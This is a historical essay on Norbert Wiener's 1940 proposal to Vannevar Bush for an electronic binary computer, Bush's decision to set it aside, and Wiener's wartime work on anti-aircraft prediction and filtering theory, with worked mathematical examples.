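# Vannevar Bush and Norbert Wiener: the 1940 computing memo, anti-aircraft prediction and cybernetics

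## Bush, Wiener and American war research in 1940

In September 1940 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener sent a proposal for a high-speed digital computing machine to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the United States government's new committee for weapons research. The two men had by then worked together on and off for well over a decade, much of the time on calculating machines. Bush thought the machine would take too long to develop to help in the war, and he set the proposal aside. Wiener turned to predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and Bush's committee paid for the work. That work became one of the origins of cybernetics, Wiener's name for the joint study of control and communication in animals and machines. After the war Wiener publicly refused to help military research.

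### Two careers at MIT

Bush (1890–1974) came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a graduate student in 1915, took his doctorate in engineering the next year and worked on submarine detection during the First World War. Wiesner (1979), in *Vannevar Bush*, remembered him as an ingenious engineer but above all a statesman. In the 1920s Bush studied the stability of electric power networks, or whether a set of linked generators would settle down after a lightning strike or a sudden load, or swing further out of step. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, traces Bush's calculating machines to this problem. In 1925 Bush and a colleague proposed to follow a disturbance through a network in small time steps, which required a great deal of tedious calculation. Bush later recalled being "thoroughly stuck" because he could not solve the equations, as quoted in the Computer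 History Museum's *Bush's Analog Solution*.

Bush's students built a series of machines to solve equations he was stuck on, ending in 1931 with the differential analyzer, which made him well known. He became MIT's vice-president and dean of engineering in 1932 and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private body that funds scientific research, in 1939. He also chaired the government's advisory committee on aeronautics.

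Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy who graduated from Tufts College at fourteen and earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen. He studied at Cambridge under Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy, calculated artillery range tables in the First World War, and joined MIT's mathematics department in 1919. Much of his research concerned harmonic analysis, the splitting of a varying quantity into regular waves of different frequencies. Electrical engineers needed this technique, and Wiener wrote in his memoir *I Am a Mathematician* (1956) that Bush sometimes asked him for advice. He also wrote a supplementary chapter on harmonic methods for Bush's textbook on electrical circuits.

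Wiener was at a Boston theater when he had an idea for a machine that would calculate with light, and he walked out of the play to work on it. Light would pass through two masks, one behind the other, each cut or shaded to represent a function. The total light passing through both would measure the integral of the two functions' product. Wiener took the plan to Bush the next day. Both Bush (1931), in *The Differential Analyzer*, and Bush (1936), in *Instrumental Analysis*, credit Wiener with first suggesting the method. Wiener could not have built the machine himself. He called himself one of the clumsiest of men, unable to join two wires properly, and he admired Bush as someone who "thinks with his hands as well as with his brain".

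Around 1930 Wiener thought of a second invention, a new kind of adjustable electrical network whose effect on signals of different frequencies an engineer could alter. He asked Bush for a student to help, and Bush sent him Yuk Wing Lee, a young engineer from China. By Wiener's account, his own first design would have worked but wasted parts, and Lee saw how one part could do several jobs at once. Lee calculated the components and built a model that performed as predicted the first time. The Bell Telephone Laboratories bought the patent but used it only as a threat to competitors. By 1940, then, Wiener had experience of engineering design, though other people had done the building.

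### Calculating by measurement and by digits

Bush's and Wiener's machines had so far been analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as shaft rotations, voltages or amounts of light. A digital computer, which Wiener also called "numerical", represents numbers by digits and calculates by rules of arithmetic. In his memoir, Wiener explained the difference by multiplying 7 by 5 both ways.

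For the analog method, he used an electrodynamometer, an instrument in which two coils attract each other with a force proportional to the product of the currents they carry. If seven units of current flow through one coil and five through the other, the pointer moves to a position proportional to 35. The user sets up a physical situation that follows the same law as multiplication and measures the result, so no arithmetic takes place.

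The digital method works on written symbols. Wiener used the binary scale, which has only the digits 0 and 1 and in which each place is worth twice the place to its right:

```
      111      7 = 4 + 2 + 1
    × 101      5 = 4 + 1
    -----
      111
    11100
    -----
    11211      column sums before carrying
   100011      after carrying: 32 + 2 + 1 = 35
```

In binary, the only multiplication fact needed is "one times one is one", and the rest of the work is shifting, adding and carrying. To do this, a machine needs only parts with two clearly distinct states, on and off.

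Analog and digital machines can both multiply 7 by 5, but the difference between them matters with longer numbers. Wiener observed that very few physical measurements are accurate to better than one part in ten thousand, or four decimal digits (not quite fourteen binary ones). The product of 5,678 and 4,321 is 24,534,638. An analog instrument accurate to one part in ten thousand could be wrong by about 2,450, so the last four digits would be unreliable. To gain one more reliable digit, its builder must make every measurement ten times more precise, whereas a digital machine needs only another wheel or circuit, with no added precision in the existing parts.

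Wiener also claimed that speed was an advantage of digital machines, but in 1940 that was mostly a forecast. Desk calculators used toothed wheels, and in large punched-card installations people still carried stacks of cards from one machine to the next, as Bush complained in a 1936 lecture. In the same lecture, Bush said it was time to build a numerical machine that would carry out any chosen sequence of operations automatically, and he soon started a digital project at MIT.

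### What the differential analyzer could do

The differential analyzer solved ordinary differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change as a single variable, often time, changes. It was a long table of interconnecting shafts. Each shaft represented a quantity in the equation, and the angle the shaft had turned represented the quantity's value.

Its central part was the integrator, a small wheel resting on the face of a rotating disc. The wheel turns faster the farther it is from the disc's center. If the disc rotates in step with *x* while a screw sets the wheel's distance from the center equal to *y*, the wheel's total rotation gives the integral ∫*y dx*. Bush showed how to use integrators to solve equations. If the wheel's output drives the screw that sets *y*, then *y* must always equal ∫*y dx*. This is the same as requiring d*y*/d*x* = *y*, so the machine can only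 trace the solution of that equation, an exponential curve. Harder equations needed more integrators, with gears to add and multiply. The 1931 machine had six integrators.

According to Bush, an operator with the diagrams ready could set up a problem in a few hours, and a typical solution then took about ten minutes. The machine could also handle functions known only as plotted curves, such as the air resistance on a falling body. Someone at a side table turned a crank to keep a pointer on the curve. Bush aimed for a precision of one part in a thousand in each unit. In forty test runs, one integrator had an average error of 0.032 percent and a largest error of 0.12 percent. Small errors could add up when the units ran together. When Bush had the machine trace the same circle for an hour, the radius of the last circle differed from that of the first by about one percent. This was far less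 precise than Wiener's limit of one part in ten thousand, but good enough for much engineering work.

Physicists also used the differential analyzer. Owens records in *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* that a study of cosmic rays in the earth's magnetic field occupied five staff members and eighteen students for thirty weeks. In 1936 the Rockefeller Foundation gave MIT $85,000 for a larger analyzer, also analog, that would switch between problems automatically. It was still unfinished in 1940.

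Functions of several variables were another matter. The temperature of a metal plate depends on two directions across the plate and on time, and it obeys a partial differential equation, an equation for a quantity that varies with several variables at once:

∂*u*/∂*t* = *k*(∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*²)

Here *u* is the temperature and *k* measures how readily the metal conducts heat. How fast each point warms or cools depends on the temperatures around it, so the temperatures across the whole plate have to be calculated together. Each shaft in the analyzer could represent only one value at a time by its angle. Following a modest grid of 100 by 100 points directly would therefore have required 10,000 shafts and at least as many integrators.

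Bush acknowledged in 1936 that his differential analyzer could handle partial differential equations only indirectly, by way of special curves along which some of them reduce to ordinary differential equations. This was a limit of the analyzer more than of analog methods in general. Bush described using fluid flowing between two plates to imitate the flow of heat, and Bissell (2004) notes that engineers had used electrical networks on problems with partial differential equations since the 1920s. But each such model suited a narrow class of problems. Wiener recalled that Bush had asked him how to extend the analyzer to partial differential equations, and Wiener proposed his 1940 machine in answer.

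### The National Defense Research Committee

In June 1940, with France about to fall, Bush took a plan for a civilian weapons-research body to President Franklin Roosevelt, who approved it in less than ten minutes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was established on 27 June with Bush as chairman. Its members included the presidents of MIT, Harvard and the Bell Telephone Laboratories, and one officer each from the army and the navy. Critics called it an end run around the established military laboratories, and Bush agreed in his 1970 memoir, quoted by Mindell, that this "is exactly what it was."

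The committee worked mainly by choosing problems and contracting universities and companies to work on them. Bush set up four divisions and split them into sections by field. Section D-2 handled fire control, the calculations and machinery that aim a gun at a target. Bush picked Warren Weaver to run it. Weaver was a mathematician who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation and had arranged the money for Bush's new analyzer. He recruited Thornton Fry, head of mathematical research at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, and Samuel Caldwell, who had built analyzers with Bush at MIT.

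The NDRC group was a small circle of friends who were new to gunnery. Mindell argues that this helped them. They brought mathematics that the field had lacked, and a presidential order gave them access to army and navy establishments that barely communicated with each other. But the navy kept its own fire control largely outside the NDRC until late in the war, so Section D-2 concentrated on the army's anti-aircraft guns.

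Wiener had favored a different arrangement, but it was not adopted. When Bush sent the MIT faculty a questionnaire on how to use scientists in a war, Wiener suggested small voluntary teams drawn from several sciences. Each team would solve a problem, hand the solution to a development group and move on together to the next problem. He distrusted plans that assigned each man a narrow task from above.

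### The anti-aircraft problem

Bush had worried about anti-aircraft defense since before the war. His work on aeronautics showed him how quickly bombers were gaining speed and height, and in March 1939 he wrote to Frank Jewett of the Bell Telephone Laboratories that the subject was "not receiving the attention it should have". By the autumn of 1940 German bombers were attacking British cities. Wiener recalled that he and his colleagues expected America's first task would be to keep Britain in the war, and that they saw the bomber and the submarine as the two chief threats to it.

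Anti-aircraft guns were hard to aim because the target moved so far while the shell was in the air. An aircraft flying at 100 meters per second covers two kilometers during a twenty-second shell flight, so the gun must aim ahead of it. Gunners on ships and coasts had dealt with slower targets and had time to calculate with crude manual devices. An anti-aircraft battery used a director, a complete aiming computer. One of its functions was prediction, in which it estimated from the aircraft's past positions where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

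The army was unhappy with its current director, the M-4, made by the Sperry Gyroscope Company. Several of its operations depended on soldiers turning wheels to keep pairs of dials matched. In October 1940, Colonel William Bowen of the army's Coastal Artillery Board told Weaver's group that this caused large errors once the guns were firing. In September, Weaver had watched an M-4 working with new power controls for the guns and found the motion slow and often jerky. The controls were servomechanisms, powered devices that follow a command by negative feedback, which means they measure the remaining error and use that measurement to reduce it.

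That summer Weaver had drawn up a list of pressing problems, including faster automatic controls for light guns, improvements to the equipment of heavy ones, better servomechanisms and a mathematical study of errors. The list did not include a general-purpose computing machine. Section D-2 held its first formal meeting in September in Hanover, New Hampshire, where Wiener was attending a meeting of the American Mathematical Society at Dartmouth College. The section began awarding contracts in November.

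### The surviving evidence

Wiener's memo and the letters around it date from the weeks in question and show what he proposed and how Bush answered, though Bush's polite refusal may not give all his reasons. The technical reports and test results record the design of Wiener's predictor and its measured errors on particular flight paths, but not how it would have performed in battle. Members of Section D-2 also wrote diary entries after each visit, meeting or important telephone call and circulated them among themselves. Mindell, who relies heavily on these diaries, points out that secrecy made them frank, but they still record officials' opinions of contractors and rivals whose work they were judging. Wiener told the story later in *Cybernetics* (1948) and again in 1956, and Bush published his memoir, *Pieces of the Action*, in 1970. Both men explained their motives more freely in these accounts,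 but by then they knew that digital computers had succeeded, and they could misremember events. For example, Wiener placed the Dartmouth meeting in August 1940, while Mindell dates it to September, and Wiener admitted he could not remember whether Bush's questionnaire came before or after it.

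## The written proposal: Wiener's digital machine and Bush's reply

On 20 September 1940 Wiener sent Bush a letter and a memorandum on solving partial differential equations by machine. The memo stayed unpublished until Wiener's collected works came out between 1976 and 1984. *The Wiener Memorandum on the Mechanical Solution of Partial Differential Equations* (Masani, Randell and Saeks, 1987) then reproduced it in the *Annals of the History of Computing*. Wiener also described the machine in his books of 1948 and 1956. This account relies on those two books and on historians.

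### The Dartmouth demonstration

Shortly before he wrote to Bush, Wiener tried out a digital calculator. George Stibitz, a mathematician at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, had made a binary adder at his kitchen table in November 1937 from relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), light bulbs, batteries and strips of tin can. According to the website History of Information, Stibitz and his colleague Samuel Williams then built the Complex Number Calculator, which began work in January 1940. It handled complex numbers, the two-part numbers that telephone engineers use to describe alternating currents.

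Stibitz presented the calculator at the Dartmouth meeting, although the machine stayed in New York. Thornton Fry, whom Weaver recruited to Section D-2, typed a problem into a teletype connected to it by telephone line, and the answer came back on the same teletype. IEEE Computer Society's *George Robert Stibitz* names Wiener among those who then used the calculator. Another was the physicist John Mauchly, who later helped design the electronic computer ENIAC.

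The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 11th* dates the demonstration to 11 September, two days after Stibitz first tested the line, although Wiener remembered it as taking place in August. That left Wiener only nine days to write the memo, but he had already done some of the thinking. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) dated his work on machines for partial differential equations to the summer of 1940. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) recalled that he had already thought of using a kind of television scanning. The demonstration convinced him that the machine should be binary and electronic, and he discussed it with his colleague Norman Levinson on the way home.

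### How the machine would work

Wiener proposed to treat a function of several variables the way a television camera treats a picture, reading the brightness line by line to produce a single stream of signals. The machine would hold the temperatures across a metal plate, for example, as a long list of numbers and run through the list repeatedly. One fast arithmetic unit could then serve every point on the plate.

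Wiener's books give no formula for this step, but a standard method shows what the arithmetic unit would have to do at each point:

new *u* = *u* + *r*(left + right + above + below − 4*u*)

Here *u* is the temperature at the point, the four words stand for the temperatures of its neighbors, and *r* depends on the metal, the spacing of the grid and the length of the time step. If *r* is ¼, one neighbor is at 40 degrees, and the point and its other three neighbors are at 20, then the neighbors add up to 100 and the bracket comes to 20. The new temperature is 25 degrees, the average of the four neighbors. A gambler who repeatedly stepped from the point to a random neighbor and won an amount equal to its temperature would also average 25 per step in the long run. This may be why Wiener in 1956 likened his method to the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer solves an equation by simulating a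 game of chance many times.

The work mounts up quickly. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from Wiener. A grid of 100 by 100 points has 10,000 temperatures. If the edges of the plate stay at fixed temperatures, about 10,000 sweeps of the grid will reduce the most persistent unevenness to less than one percent of its starting size. That makes 100 million updates:

| Time per update | Time for 100 million updates |
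|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | about 230 days |
| 10 microseconds | about 17 minutes |

The slower speed is Bush's March 1940 estimate for one multiplication on an electronic machine. Wiener had in mind millionths of a second per operation.

So much repetition also magnifies errors. If an analog part were wrong by one part in ten thousand, always in the same direction, then 10,000 uncorrected repetitions could produce an error as large as the quantity itself. A digital machine that carried ten decimal digits would, on the same pessimistic assumption, be wrong by about one part in a million. From these needs for speed and accuracy Wiener derived five requirements, which he listed in 1948:

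1. The central adding and multiplying unit works with digits, like a desk calculator, and not by measurement.
2. Electronic tubes do the switching, because they act faster than gears or relays.
3. The unit adds and multiplies on the scale of two.
4. The machine carries out the whole sequence of operations, including any logical decisions, and nobody intervenes between the entry of the data and the final results.
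5. The machine can record data quickly, hold them, read them quickly and erase them quickly, and then use the same space again.

Wiener preferred tubes because a stream of electrons has far less inertia than a metal wheel, and because it is easier to make up for electrical losses with an amplifier than to get rid of friction. The fourth requirement also followed from the need for speed. If an operator spent one minute on the machine after each sweep, the 17-minute calculation above would take a week.

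Wiener's argument for the scale of two started from the flip-flop, an electronic circuit with two stable states. Three flip-flops together have eight possible states, too few for the ten decimal digits, while four have sixteen. A designer who wants decimal digits must therefore build sixteen states and ignore six of them. Wiener calculated the waste as 6/16, or 37.5 percent, on the principle that the expense of a machine depends on everything it could do, including the things it never does. Stibitz's calculator had this waste because it used four binary digits for each decimal digit. But the saving in parts from using pure binary is less than 37.5 percent. A ten-digit decimal number needs 40 two-state parts in Stibitz's kind of code and 34 in pure binary, a saving of 15 percent.

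Storage was harder. Punched cards can hold binary digits as holes and blanks, but a mechanical punch is far too slow, and in the plate example one card for each new temperature would mean 100 million cards. Wiener considered punching with electric sparks, which would be faster but use just as much paper. He settled on steel tape that an electromagnet could mark, read and erase. The magnetic layer had to be very thin so that the marks could be packed closely, so he proposed putting it on a stronger, non-magnetic backing. He considered iron on brass and paper coated with iron oxide, the second of which he believed a colleague had suggested.

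Tape might still have been too slow. At 10 microseconds per update, it would have had to deliver 100,000 numbers per second. Even with a separate track for each binary digit and ten marks to the millimeter, it would have had to run past the reading heads at ten meters per second. Burke, a historian of American codebreaking machines, writes in *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document* that the lack of high-speed memory frustrated all the computer builders of the 1940s.

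### What kind of computer it was

Both of Wiener's books describe a digital machine with electronic tubes and binary arithmetic. Only the 1956 version mentions magnetic tape, and it omits the 1948 rule against human intervention. In both versions, the machine is meant for one class of problem, partial differential equations. Its arithmetic unit and storage would have suited many other calculations, but a general-purpose computer must also let its user change the sequence of operations freely. Wiener wrote in 1948 that the sequence should "be laid out on the machine itself", which could mean permanent wiring or connections that an operator changes for each job.

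The machine was not a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data and can alter those instructions as it runs. Wiener's fifth requirement covers only data. History of Information likewise credits the memo with every feature of an electronic digital computer except a stored program.

Wiener did not claim to have invented these ideas alone. In 1948 he wrote that they were in the spirit of the time and that he hoped his memo had helped to make them popular among engineers. Since the memo was unpublished, any such influence must have come through private copies and conversation. Wiener tried to spread the idea of fast binary machines, but not always successfully. At Harvard he admired the computer that Howard Aiken was building from relays, but found that Aiken regarded electronic switching as unnecessary and even "ethically sloppy". By 1956 Wiener was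 prouder of the proposal, writing that he had been right some ten years before the techniques existed to prove it.

### Bush's reply

The source for Bush's answer is Wiener's 1956 paraphrase. Bush saw possibilities in the idea but thought them too far in the future to matter in the war. He encouraged Wiener to return to it after the war and meanwhile to work on something of more immediate use. In 1948 Wiener had given only this reason, saying the proposal did not have a high enough priority. In 1956 he added that he later learned Bush had a low opinion of the design, because Wiener was not an engineer and "had never put any two parts of it together". He did not say how he learned this.

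The navy's codebreakers, whose machines Burke studied, faced similar choices. They had millions of dollars and some of the best electronics engineers in the country, but they needed to read enemy messages at once. Early in 1942 they hoped to build a fully electronic version of the Bombe, the machine used against the German Enigma cipher. The version they built used spinning wheels and electrical contacts, which were reliable and quicker to develop. Burke considers such choices rational in wartime. After the war the navy ordered a general-purpose digital computer, Atlas, and had it working at the end of 1950, about three and a half years after the first contracts. At that pace, a machine begun in late 1940 would have been ready around the middle of 1944, and its builders would have had much less experience.

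Electronic digital machines did contribute to the war, however. In Britain the engineer Thomas Flowers designed Colossus, which helped to break German ciphers about two years before ENIAC was completed. Colossus had a single purpose and a customer who needed it urgently, whereas Wiener, at least in the reasons he later published, had neither a customer nor a particular military problem that depended on partial differential equations. Bush's judgment was sound for the whole machine Wiener proposed, but it would have been too pessimistic about digital electronics in general.

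Distrust of untested designs fits what is known of Bush, who had built machines all his career, and is consistent with his worry about time. Wiener's plan combined fast tube circuits, automatic control and a new kind of magnetic storage, and nobody had yet made them work together. Bush had also been disappointed recently by the Comparator, a machine he built for the navy in 1938 that used light and electronics to search coded messages for repetitions. Burke describes it as unreliable. No document shows that Bush had the Comparator in mind when he answered Wiener, but he would have learned from it how far a promising electronic design could be from a dependable machine.

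Bush had a digital project of his own in 1940, so he probably did not simply prefer analog machines, although the Rockefeller analyzer gave him good reason to. From 1942 it calculated firing tables and the shapes of radar antennas, and Owens judges it the most important computer in the United States at the end of the war. It weighed almost a hundred tons and contained about two thousand tubes. In a 1992 article, the computer scientist Robert Fano attributed to Bush the remark "Those damn digital computers!", but a remark reported so long afterwards is weak evidence of Bush's views in 1940.

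### Bush's Rapid Arithmetical Machine

Bush's digital project grew out of his 1936 lecture, and he called the planned electronic computer the Rapid Arithmetical Machine. Randell (1982), in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer*, knew of no earlier project to study how to build such a computer. Bush apparently set out the design in a series of memos in 1937 and 1938, but historians have searched for them without success. The evidence comes from two reports by the engineer William Radford, some letters and a memo that Bush wrote in March 1940, six months before he heard from Wiener.

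The machine would read its data, constants and program from three separate perforated paper tapes. To calculate 3*x* + 5 for a thousand values of *x*, for example, an operator would put those values on the data tape and 3 and 5 on the constants tape. The program tape would hold the instructions to multiply, add and print, and the machine would read it again for each new value. Bush apparently did not plan for conditional branching, in which a machine chooses its next instruction according to an earlier result.

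| | Wiener's proposal | Rapid Arithmetical Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | electronic, binary | electronic, decimal |
| Storage | erasable magnetic tape | electronic registers |
| Control | sequence laid out on the machine | perforated program tape |
| Purpose | partial differential equations | any fixed sequence of arithmetic |
| State in September 1940 | design on paper | working trial circuits |

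Radford built and demonstrated several of the basic circuits, including a ring of tubes that stored one decimal digit. Bush estimated that multiplying two six-digit numbers would take 0.2 seconds, assuming 10,000 electrical pulses per second. At that rate, pulses come 100 microseconds apart, ten times as long as the complete update in the faster plate example. Wiener was therefore asking for far faster electronics than Bush's own engineers were planning for, which gave Bush a technical reason to call the proposal remote.

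The National Cash Register Company paid for the work at first, and the NDRC later supported it. Bush's committee thus funded digital research at MIT, which is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to digital machines. The funding also shows that the NDRC would sometimes pay for research that was unlikely to produce a weapon soon, although one engineer's salary was a much smaller commitment than Wiener's whole machine. When Wiener told the story of his proposal, he did not mention the project and contrasted his design only with Bush's analog machines, which made Bush look more committed to them than he was.

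The war then stopped work on Bush's machine too. Wilcox Overbeck, who had taken over from Radford in late 1939, spent about a year developing special tubes so that the machine would need fewer of them. The work ended when he moved to the atomic bomb project in early 1942. This is the strongest evidence that wartime priority motivated Bush, because he protected his own digital computer no better than Wiener's. Flowers read the surviving reports in 1979 and told Randell that the plans were practical and would probably have led to something like ENIAC.

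### ENIAC and Bush's later account

Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert led the team that completed ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania in late 1945. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Vannevar E. Bush*, a proposal asking the NDRC to fund it used the shortened title "Diff. Analyzer", which suggested a machine of Bush's type. The society repeats an explanation that the applicants feared opposition from Bush's associates. If so, the title is evidence of their fears, but not of Bush's own views. The title was also a fair description, since Burke calls ENIAC a digital electronic version of the differential analyzer.

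Army Ordnance, the branch responsible for the army's weapons, funded ENIAC. Burke explains that its computing needs were less pressing than those of the codebreakers, so it could weigh a machine's future usefulness against immediate production and give the designers time to experiment. The NDRC's fire-control group worked to tighter deadlines, but it did have people who understood digital machines. Mindell lists Stibitz among several computing pioneers who worked on control systems during the war.

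The Rapid Arithmetical Machine had some influence after work on it ended. Perry Crawford, an MIT student, used it as the starting point for his 1942 thesis on an electronic digital calculator that would predict the position of a moving target for an anti-aircraft gun. His design included a simple magnetic disk memory. Eckert said in 1980 that Crawford's thesis had prompted him and Mauchly to propose a disk that would store both data and instructions. Randell considers their proposal arguably the first documented one for a stored-program computer. Crawford later helped persuade another MIT team to give up an analog design for an aircraft simulator, and that team built Whirlwind, one of the most influential early American computers.

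In his 1970 memoir, Bush wrote that he had not invented the computer and "had little to do with that whole development". Randell thinks it unlikely that Bush had forgotten the Rapid Arithmetical Machine and suspects that he deliberately played it down.

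## Theory and tests: the anti-aircraft predictor, 1940 to 1943

After Bush set the computer aside, Wiener thought briefly about machines for coding messages and then turned to fire control. Masani (1990), in *Bigelow and Anti-Aircraft Fire Control, 1940–1945*, traces this work to a suggestion Wiener made to MIT's servomechanism engineers in early November 1940. He thought that if they fed an aircraft's position into a suitable electrical network, the output might show where the aircraft would be some seconds later. Edward Poitras of Section D-2 visited Wiener at about that time, but Poitras's diary entry for 9 November mentions only Wiener's wish to apply network theory to servomechanisms, so the idea of prediction was probably still taking shape.

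### The prediction problem

The simplest way to predict an aircraft's position after a 20-second shell flight is to multiply its present velocity by 20 seconds and add the result to its present position. For an aircraft flying at 150 meters per second, the predicted point is three kilometers ahead. This method assumes that the aircraft flies straight. If it accelerates sideways at 1 meter per second squared, about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, it ends up ½ × 1 × 20² = 200 meters from the straight line.

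Observation errors can do as much harm. Suppose the director calculates velocity from two sightings one second apart, each with an independent error of typically 10 meters. Together they produce a velocity error of about 14 meters per second, which becomes a position error of about 280 meters over 20 seconds.

Sightings ten seconds apart would reduce the 280-meter error to 28 meters. But the director would then be using the average velocity of the past ten seconds, which is out of date if the aircraft is turning. In the sideways acceleration example, the error from the turn would rise from about 210 meters with a one-second interval to 300 with a ten-second interval. The more a predictor smooths out errors of observation, the more slowly it responds to a turn.

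### Trials on the differential analyzer

Wiener approached the problem through frequencies. A network that moved every wave in a signal forward by the same time would predict the signal perfectly, but no physical network can do this, because its output would depend on input that had not yet arrived. He therefore looked for networks that came close. The simplest one multiplies the signal's present rate of change by the prediction time and adds the result to the signal's present value. This works for slow curves, but when predicting 20 seconds ahead, it magnifies a ripple with a two-second period by a factor of about 63.

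Samuel Caldwell helped Wiener try out such networks on Bush's differential analyzer, which they could easily reconnect to imitate different designs. On smooth curves, the designs they expected to perform better did so. Caldwell immediately classified the work as secret, so Wiener could no longer discuss it freely. Caldwell, himself a member of Section D-2, then submitted a proposal to the NDRC, and the section awarded a contract on 1 December 1940. Wiener hired Julian Bigelow, an engineer and amateur pilot who had worked for Sperry and IBM.

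Wiener and Bigelow ran into trouble when they tried tracks made of straight lines joined at an angle. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) reported that a network good enough for the straight parts overshot enormously at the corners. The overshoot grew exponentially with the number of sections in the network, but a network with few sections gave only rough predictions everywhere. Wiener later recalled that they repeated the test and always got the same violent oscillation. They concluded that better engineering would not remove it and that they would have to find the best compromise between accuracy and stability. That compromise depends on how often and how sharply aircraft turn, so they took a statistical approach.

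### The best prediction on average

Wiener chose to minimize the predictor's mean square error. A gunner would judge a predictor by the number of hits, but Wiener found that hits, which come in whole numbers, were hard to treat with calculus.

Let *x*(*t*) be the quantity to predict, measured from its average, and let *h* be the prediction time. The predictor forms a weighted sum of the present and past values:

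estimate of *x*(*t* + *h*) = ∫ *K*(*s*) *x*(*t* − *s*) d*s*, with *s* running from 0 to ∞

*K*(*s*) is the weight given to the value from *s* seconds ago. The integral starts at 0 because later values are not yet available. The problem is to find the best *K*.

The statistics enter through the autocorrelation φ(τ), the average product of two values of *x* that lie τ seconds apart. It is large if the quantity tends to stay on the same side of its average for that long, and zero if the two values are unrelated. Squaring the prediction error and averaging it over time gives

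mean square error = φ(0) − 2∫ *K*(*s*) φ(*s* + *h*) d*s* + ∬ *K*(*s*) *K*(*u*) φ(*s* − *u*) d*s* d*u*

At the minimum, a small change in any of the weights leaves the error unchanged to first order. This condition leads to an integral equation for *K*:

∫ *K*(*u*) φ(*s* − *u*) d*u* = φ(*s* + *h*), for every *s* ≥ 0

The equation requires the remaining error to be uncorrelated with every past observation. If an aircraft that was left of its course three seconds ago still tended to end up left of the predicted point, the predictor could do better with different weights. Wiener was fortunate that he and the mathematician Eberhard Hopf had already studied a very similar equation, now called the Wiener–Hopf equation.

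The solution is simple when the correlation decays exponentially, φ(τ) = σ² exp(−τ/*T*), where σ is the standard deviation of *x* and *T* measures how long the quantity "remembers" its past values. Try a predictor that only multiplies the present value by a number *a*. The equation becomes

*a* exp(−*s*/*T*) = exp(−(*s* + *h*)/*T*)

and *a* = exp(−*h*/*T*) satisfies it for every *s*. Older values add nothing once the present one is known. For a prediction *T*/2 ahead, *a* is 0.61. If an aircraft is now 100 meters to the left of its average course, the best prediction puts it 61 meters to the left.

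The typical error of this predictor is σ√(1 − *a*²), while assuming no change gives an error of σ√(2 − 2*a*). The advantage of the best predictor grows with the prediction time, but so does its own error:

| Prediction time | Multiply present value by | Error of best predictor | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*/2 | 0.61 | 0.80 σ | 0.89 σ |
| *T* | 0.37 | 0.93 σ | 1.12 σ |
| 2*T* | 0.14 | 0.99 σ | 1.32 σ |

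At 2*T* the best predictor is hardly better than always guessing the average, which has an error of σ. Knowing the statistics cannot help much when the shell flies for longer than the aircraft's movements stay correlated.

### Filtering out noise

The director receives the aircraft's true position plus tracking errors, which engineers call noise. If the noise has autocorrelation φₙ and is unrelated to the true motion, the equation becomes

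∫ *K*(*u*) [φ(*s* − *u*) + φₙ(*s* − *u*)] d*u* = φ(*s* + *h*), for every *s* ≥ 0

The noise appears only on the left, because the predictor receives it but should not predict it. With *h* = 0, the solution estimates the present true position. A device that uses these weights is called a Wiener filter. Suppose that the aircraft typically strays 20 meters from its average course and that the tracking error is typically 10 meters. With a single observation, the best estimate is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8 times the observed deviation, which reduces the typical error from 10 meters to 8.9. Using past observations as well can reduce it further.

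The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published much of the mathematics first. In a 1950 lecture, *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, Wiener said that he had started independently about a year after Kolmogorov's first paper. Kolmogorov had worked mainly on the smallest possible error for data at separate instants. Wiener worked in continuous time and wanted a method that would achieve the smallest error with an actual device, which led him to filtering. He had already acknowledged in his 1942 report that Kolmogorov had developed an essentially similar method somewhat earlier. He later wrote that all his "really deep ideas" had been in Kolmogorov's work before they were in his own.

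### The "yellow peril"

Section D-2 gave Wiener a second contract, worth $2,000, to write up the theory. The NDRC circulated his report, *The Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*, under restriction in February 1942. Engineers called it the "yellow peril" because of its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. Wiener explained how to calculate the best predictors and filters, design circuits for them and handle several related quantities at once. He also covered how to estimate a rate of change from noisy data, which every director had to do to find an aircraft's velocity.

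Wiener later claimed that other workers had used his ideas to make a definite improvement in practice, especially in filtering out errors of observation. Some did take up his ideas during the war, led by Ralph Phillips at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the NDRC's center for radar research. George Stibitz also extended the theory. But engineers at MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory did not use Wiener's methods for most of the war.

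The report had more influence after its public release in 1949. Hathcock, Sheehy and colleagues (2016), in *Noise Filtering and Prediction in Biological Signaling Networks*, describe how Hendrik Bode and Claude Shannon restated the theory much more simply in 1950. Rudolf Kalman and Richard Bucy later developed filters used in the Apollo spacecraft's navigation computers. Hathcock and colleagues apply Wiener's filter to chemical signals in living cells.

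### The light-spot simulator

By June 1941 Wiener and Bigelow had designed an electrical predictor and presented it to engineers at the Bell Telephone Laboratories who were working on electrical directors. In October Weaver wrote that the theory probably represented "about the ultimate that could be accomplished", but he doubted that anyone could turn it into a design for mass production.

The apparatus needed circuits that responded over many seconds. Engineers normally built such circuits with coils, but large coils have unwanted electrical resistance. Wiener credited Bigelow with finding a way to build the circuits with only amplifiers, capacitors and resistors. To test the predictor, the two men also needed tracks that were irregular in the way a pilot's course might be. Bigelow built a simulator in which clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall and an operator tried to follow it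 with a second spot.

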